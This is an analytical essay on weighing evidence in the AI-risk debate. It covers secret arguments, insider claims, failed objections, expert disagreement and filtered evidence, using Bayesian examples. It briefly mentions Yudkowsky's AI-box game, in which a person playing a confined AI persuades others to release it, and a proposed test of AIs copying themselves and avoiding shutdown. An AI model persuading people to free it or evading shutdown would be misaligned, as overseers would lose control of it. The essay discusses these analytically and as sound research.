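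However, people without a good argument can also claim to have one they can't share. The claim favours H only if people who have a good argument are more likely to make it than people who don't. If 20% of those who have one would make the claim and only 10% of those who don't, it favours H by a factor of 1.5. If instead 30% of those without one would make it, the claim counts against H by a factor of about 1.3. A reader should therefore consider how often the speaker has made such claims before and whether a good argument later appeared.

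In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because the results might help people build dangerous AI faster. In 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed. Outsiders who had assumed that the secrecy concealed a breakthrough were wrong. But MIRI had not claimed a breakthrough, and one case is weak evidence about how often secret research succeeds.

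Proponents can support a claim without publishing the argument behind it. In 2002 Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade another person, through typed messages, to let it out. Two people who had been sure they would refuse let him out and confirmed it publicly, but he has never released the conversations. He later played three more games and won only one. The results are evidence that a person playing the AI can sometimes persuade others to let it out, even though nobody outside the games can judge the arguments he used.

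A trusted reviewer can similarly vouch for an argument that is too dangerous to publish. Suppose she would endorse 90% of good arguments and 10% of bad ones, and that proponents of a false view would send her a bad argument if they had no good one. Her endorsement would then favour H by a factor of about 2.8, compared with a factor of four for publishing a good argument that everyone could check. Private review therefore preserves most of the evidence, so the danger of publishing is not enough to excuse a group that refuses private review as well.

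### Claims by people with inside information

Leaders of AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

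Statements like these are evidence because the speakers are in a position to know, but the speakers also have reasons to make them even if the facts are less impressive. Investors may pay more for a company whose systems speed up its own research, and a leader who wants governments to act may stress how fast things are moving. If a leader would make a claim 90% of the time when it's true and 60% of the time when it's false, hearing it multiplies the odds that it's true by only 1.5. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a speaker who can't prove what she says can convey less as her interests move further from her listener's, and eventually nothing.

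The companies did publish some evidence. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That supports Amodei's claim for his own company, although Anthropic used its own systems to make the ratings and found no fully autonomous research. The figure doesn't cover the rest of the industry. OpenAI's announcement helps a little there, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. That figure is more credible than the word "intern", because a company that only wanted to impress people would have had little reason to release it.

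Sincere insiders can also give the wrong impression. The Anthropic employees had little reason to deceive METR when they told it how much more productive AI had made them, but an outsider who heard only their estimates could easily have expected far more progress than METR measured.

The disclosure result also doesn't justify concluding that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report was bad for the claim of acceleration. METR had seen the redacted material and took it into account, so it served as the trusted reviewer. Readers also don't know which audience mattered most to Anthropic, so they can't tell which way it would want to mislead people. Evidence of faster research might attract investors but worry regulators, and some details could help competitors.

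Companies could make their future silence more informative by promising now to publish the same figures on fixed dates, whatever the results. If Anthropic promised to report every six months how much of its research Claude leads, using a method outsiders could check, a missing report would be hard to explain as ordinary secrecy. Without such a promise, Anthropic could stop publishing the figure because it had fallen, because it had risen alarmingly, or because the staff who compiled it had moved to other work, and outsiders would have little basis for telling which.

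## What it shows when objections fail or experts stay unconvinced

Critics have been attacking the case for AI catastrophe for about twenty years, and both sides treat the outcome of that debate as evidence about AI. Supporters point out that nobody has refuted the case, while opponents point out that many capable people have studied it and remain unconvinced.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the first kind of inference in 2013, in *The failure of counter-arguments argument*. A well-written case can carry a reader away whether its author is Karl Marx, a creationist or Yudkowsky. Science can refute the creationist and history can judge Marx, but neither can yet settle a claim about superintelligence. If the reader finds no flaw herself, she has learned only that she can't find one. Armstrong therefore suggests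 looking at what happened to the critics:

1. Opposing experts know the subject and want to expose the argument's weaknesses.
2. If they found a serious flaw, or if supporters had to keep patching the argument, a reader should lower her credence in it.
3. By conservation of expected evidence, she should therefore raise her credence when the critics try and fail.

Armstrong thought critics of the AI risk argument had constantly failed. Karnofsky had recently criticised MIRI's focus on AI risk, and Armstrong and Yudkowsky had both replied mainly by repeating earlier points with a different emphasis. Armstrong attributed 70% of the argument's strength to failed objections and only 30% to the argument itself. He would have gone above 70% if the most prominent people in AI had seriously tried to refute the argument.

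The third step is valid, but how much credence should rise depends on how likely the critics were to succeed. Let s be the chance that they would expose a fatal flaw if there was one, and suppose they never seem to succeed against a sound argument. Their failure then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 1 / (1 − s). Suppose the argument and the failed objections together provide five bits of evidence, and Armstrong's percentages are shares of those bits. The failed objections then provide 3.5 bits, a factor of about 11, which requires s to be about 0.91. A 91% chance of exposing any fatal flaw is hard to believe when, by Armstrong's account, the field's leading experts hadn't properly tried.

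### Who decides that an objection failed

One reader replied that creationists also find every objection to creationism unconvincing. Armstrong accepted that he had no objective test, since Karnofsky and the other critics hadn't committed any logical fallacies. He said his verdict was a judgement call, but that anyone who shared it should become more confident in the argument.

A reader who sees objections fail should become more confident, but how much depends on how well she judges objections. Suppose critics have a 60% chance of finding a fatal flaw if there is one. An impartial reader who recognises 90% of good objections should multiply her odds that there is no fatal flaw by 2.2 when she sees no objection succeed. A committed believer who recognises only 20% will think more objections fail, but should multiply her odds by only 1.1. These numbers are illustrative, as are the other likelihoods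 below.

Some of Armstrong's readers thought that strong counter-evidence makes committed people believe even more firmly, but others doubted that this "backfire effect" was real. The more recent *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which personalised, evidence-based conversations with an AI system substantially and durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Even firm believers can apparently recognise some good objections. To avoid relying on believers, one of Armstrong's readers suggested taking unconvinced people through the argument, an objection and the reply, and asking them only whether the objection worked.

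Armstrong found that answering critics became a "paint-by-numbers process" of showing that whatever they proposed wouldn't make AI safe. He saw this as a sign that the argument was strong. But showing that a safeguard could fail is much easier than showing that it would, and someone with a weak argument could do it too. Since such replies are available whether or not the argument is sound, they provide no evidence that it is.

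### How hard the critics had tried

Armstrong could think of only one expert, Robin Hanson, who had engaged seriously with the argument and still rejected it. Someone who dismisses it after thinking about the subject for five minutes has hardly tested it, so far fewer people had tested the argument than had criticized it.

Critics also repeated each other. One reader argued that if a hundred experts make the same mistaken objection, the later ones add very little evidence. Armstrong disagreed, saying the repetition suggests that the experts can't find a better one. The reader answered that they may all have stopped at the first objection that people with their training would think of, and missed a less obvious flaw. Armstrong's argument holds only if the experts kept looking after their first objection failed.

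The argument was also hard to find and read. One reader complained that Armstrong had linked to a long document by Yudkowsky that had no abstract or clear thesis, and asked which claim the failed objections were supposed to support. Another said critics had to read half of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, to understand one part of the case. A third warned that anyone who controls a discussion can let in only the bad criticisms. Armstrong thought it reasonable to assume that good criticisms would have been published where people could find them.

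The failure of a narrow objection is weak evidence. Suppose an objection has a 20% chance of success and would lower a reader's credence in catastrophe from 50% to 45% if it succeeded. Its failure should raise her credence by only 1.25 percentage points. Refuting the claim that one particular safeguard will work usually has a similarly small effect, because many other things could still prevent a catastrophe.

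One reader would rather check an argument directly, for example by looking for mathematical errors in Svante Arrhenius's early prediction of global warming and comparing its assumptions with other sources. He also pointed out that people can fake the signs that an argument has survived criticism. Armstrong replied that one person's brainpower is overrated, and that a large group of experts is more likely to find a flaw. Armstrong is right if the experts have looked, but if they haven't, a careful reader may be the first to test the argument properly.

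More experts have examined the arguments since 2013. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has often debated the dangers of AI with his friend Yann LeCun, who is far less worried. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers the common objections one by one and finds that many are intuitions from people who feel certain there is no danger but offer "no convincing chain of reasoning". His verdict is better evidence than Armstrong's because he knows the technology well and had not expected systems as capable as ChatGPT for decades. But he is now a leading advocate of one side, so an impartial judge would still be useful.

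### When nobody finds a rival theory

Some physicists are very confident in string theory even though experiments are far from being able to test its distinctive predictions. This is partly because long searches have found no other theory that does the same job. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) work out when failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the existing theory is empirically adequate, or consistent with all past and future observations.

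String theory makes no predictions about whether physicists will find a rival, so the failure can't support it directly. It can do so by suggesting that few rivals exist. If few other theories fit the data, a search is more likely to find none, and the theory that scientists already have is more likely to be adequate. The proof needs five conditions:

1. If a person knew how many rivals existed, learning whether scientists had found one wouldn't change her view of the theory.
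2. The number of rivals is independent of how hard the problem is.
3. Having more rivals never makes a fruitless search more likely, and having a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. Having more rivals never makes the existing theory more likely to be adequate.
5. She is unsure how many rivals exist, and somewhere in the range she considers possible, having more of them lowers both the chance of a fruitless search and the chance that the theory is adequate.

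Under these conditions, a failed search for rivals must raise the theory's probability. This holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many rivals, as long as she isn't certain.

The increase may be small, since the search may have failed only because the problem is too hard for today's scientists. Suppose few rivals and many rivals are equally likely, and the problem is equally likely to be moderately or very hard. The table gives the chance that a search finds nothing.

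| Problem | Few rivals | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Very hard | 0.95 | 0.8 |

If the theory has a 60% chance of being adequate when there are few rivals and a 20% chance when there are many, a fruitless search raises its probability from 40% to 46%. The same search raises the probability that the problem is very hard from 50% to 66%.

Philosophers disagree about how much the theorem achieves. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical tests. Tushar Menon objects that the support is significant only if a person starts with implausible probabilities for the number of rivals. Dawid's reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, argues that those probabilities are plausible in a successful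 research field.

That defence doesn't extend easily to AI. Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of rivals from the track record of similar theories. If several theories in a research programme have made correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, and so perhaps the next theory has few as well. They admit that philosophical theories have no such record, and theories of superintelligence don't have one either.

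The argument doesn't support any of the main models of transformative AI anyway, because each already has known rivals. Yudkowsky's model, Christiano's, *AI 2027* and the normal-technology view all remain compatible with most of the observations so far.

The argument applies better to the narrower claim that superintelligence can't be controlled. Bengio stresses that people who tell him not to worry can't offer a technical method for satisfactorily controlling even today's most advanced general-purpose systems. If many such methods existed, someone would probably have found one, so the failure to find one is some evidence that few or none exist. But we would also expect this failure if methods exist and are hard to find. The second condition is doubtful here too, because whatever makes control hard may also reduce the number of methods that work. Herzberg (2014) singles out this condition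 in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* and proves a more general version of the theorem.

### Eight weeks of argument

Another of Armstrong's readers argued that if an argument gains support when experts can't refute it, it should lose support when it can't convince them. Armstrong agreed that this follows from conservation of expected evidence, but called it a small worry because he suspected that the experts weren't being rational about AI risk. Someone else added that the inference is strong only if a good argument would probably have convinced the experts. For example, people don't doubt evolution because it fails to convince an expert creationist.

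In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments before and didn't have enough time to absorb them.

The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two AI experts, who had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people worried about AI, mostly researchers who worked on AI safety or had a broad knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of this second group.

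This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on the most important century and questioned AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they summarised each other's views. Participants also forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or destitute for at least a million years.

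| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts. The change was modest, and three of the six were responding to news that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

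Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. They also agreed about a good deal. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

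The groups proposed about 250 questions that might settle their dispute by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Conservation of expected evidence helps explain why the figure is so low. Two people can expect the answer to a question to narrow the gap between them only if they give different probabilities to the possible answers, and in the 2022 tournament the two sides had often agreed about the near future. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues make the related point in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that if a single question could resolve most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

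### Two readings of the result

Some people count the result as evidence against the case for catastrophe. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and careful people with good forecasting records studied this one for weeks without changing their minds. The worried participants also had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, their work is among the most important in history. The sceptics had little to lose by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2%.

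Others reply that the sceptics were the wrong people to ask. Superforecasters earn their reputations on political and economic questions that resolve within months, and several sceptics admitted that the technical questions were outside their expertise. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were further off than experts about when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters expected it in 2035 and experts in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The organisers had also chosen the sceptics for their scepticism, so only their failure to change their minds, and not their initial disagreement, could be evidence.

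How much that failure counts against the argument depends on how likely a strong argument was to persuade the sceptics. Suppose a reader starts with 50% credence that the argument is strong, and the sceptics had a 95% chance of staying below 1% if it was weak. If a strong argument had an 80% chance of moving them above 1%, the reader's credence should fall to 17% when they stay below it. If it had only a 30% chance, her credence should fall to 42%.

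I think the second figure is closer. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would influence them more. Scholars in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often change sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents reported that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% said it was complicated.

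Percentages also make the sceptics look less responsive than they were. Someone at 0.1% who accepts an argument that multiplies her odds by five only moves to 0.5%. In odds, the sceptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2 and the worried group's fell by a factor of 1.3. The gap between the medians shrank from 8.4 bits to 7.7, which is still about a 200-fold difference in odds.

Armstrong could cite the same eight weeks as support for his side, because the sceptics had plenty of time to raise objections and none brought the worried group close to 1%. But each group was judging its opponents' arguments, so anyone who counts the sceptics' resistance as evidence against the worried group's case also has to count the worried group's resistance as evidence against the sceptics' case.

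Experts' doubts are more useful as evidence when we know which step of the argument they reject. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of interviews about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, divides the dispute into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. The sceptics in the collaboration mostly accepted that powerful AI would arrive this century. They disagreed with the other participants about how soon it would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Their doubts are therefore not evidence against powerful AI arriving this century, and they count against the other premises only to the extent that the sceptics were good judges of each.

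### Evidence from a one-sided search

Some readers count the arguments on each side to avoid judging them individually. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* explains why this can mislead them even if every argument is accurate.

Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely. Each head is then one bit of evidence for the first possibility, and each tail is one bit for the second. Someone tosses the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses landed heads. The right conclusion depends on why she reported those three. The first two cases in the table are Yudkowsky's, and the third is like that of an advocate who always presents three good points if she can find them.

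| How she chose what to report | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| She had decided beforehand to report tosses 4, 6 and 9, whatever they showed | 8:1 |
| She reported every head and no tails | 1:16 |
| She picked three heads at random, and would have done so whenever there were at least three | 1.4:1 |

In the second case, the listener can infer that the other seven tosses landed tails. In the third, she learns only that there were at least three heads, which was likely with either coin.

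A community that pays people to find arguments for one conclusion is in a similar position. Suppose its researchers find an average of 1.2 plausible arguments per year of work if the conclusion is true and 1 if it is false, because clever people can find plausible arguments for almost anything. If they find arguments independently and at a steady rate, n arguments from T years of work multiply the odds by:

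1.2<sup>n</sup> × e<sup>−0.2T</sup>

Someone who ignored how long researchers spent looking for arguments would treat 20 arguments as 20 separate factors of 1.2 and multiply the odds of the conclusion by 38. The correct factor is 5.2 if finding the arguments took 10 years and 0.7 if it took 20. In the second case, the arguments count slightly against the conclusion, because researchers would have found more in that time if it were true.

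A paid researcher's argument can still be valid, and a reader who can check the reasoning should judge it on its merits. But she should give little weight to how many such arguments there are, and should ask what the same people would have published if they had found evidence for the other side.

Both camps have searched selectively for arguments. Open Philanthropy and other donors have paid many people to study how AI could cause a catastrophe, and far fewer to study why it might not. Bengio says that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and corporate lobbies with a financial interest in the outcome. Barnett and his co-authors on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* run a company that profits from automation. Companies have also spent heavily on lobbying and advertising, but these produce few careful arguments, so that camp has left fewer of them on record.

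### The thin case on the other side

People worried about AI often complain that sceptics only criticise. The worried side publishes long arguments with explicit premises that critics can attack, while sceptics pick out a weak step and seldom explain why AI will probably go well. One of Armstrong's readers thought a convincing case for safety would need a highly probable scenario in which humans and machines live in harmony indefinitely.

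Sceptics don't need to offer a scenario of their own. They can start with a low probability of catastrophe because nothing like it has ever happened, and conclude that the arguments haven't raised it much, but they do need to defend that starting point. Some sceptics have also published a positive case. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect AI to spread slowly, and Thorstad explains why he expects growth in intelligence to level off.

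The academic literature on scepticism about AI existential risk seems thin. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, Ethics and Information Technology) says that this scepticism has had extensive media coverage but "limited rigorous treatment in academic literature". It reconstructs three arguments that are common in public debate: the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

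The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Bengio answers that nobody asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change because it distracts from child labour. This dispute is about what people should discuss. Talk of a danger can be distracting even if the danger is real, so refuting the objection shouldn't make anyone think catastrophe is more likely.

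The thin literature also limits what supporters can infer from the failure of objections that do concern the danger. Suppose a serious scholarly effort would have a 60% chance of finding a fatal flaw if there was one. If we are certain that scholars made that effort and found nothing, the odds that the argument is sound rise by a factor of 2.5. If there is only a one-in-four chance that they made it, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.2. Sceptics can't treat the lack of papers as support either, because scholars may have avoided the subject for reasons unrelated to whether AI is dangerous, such as a lack of funding or a fear of seeming unserious. A funder could make the next failed objection more informative by paying able critics to look for a flaw and promising to publish whatever they find.
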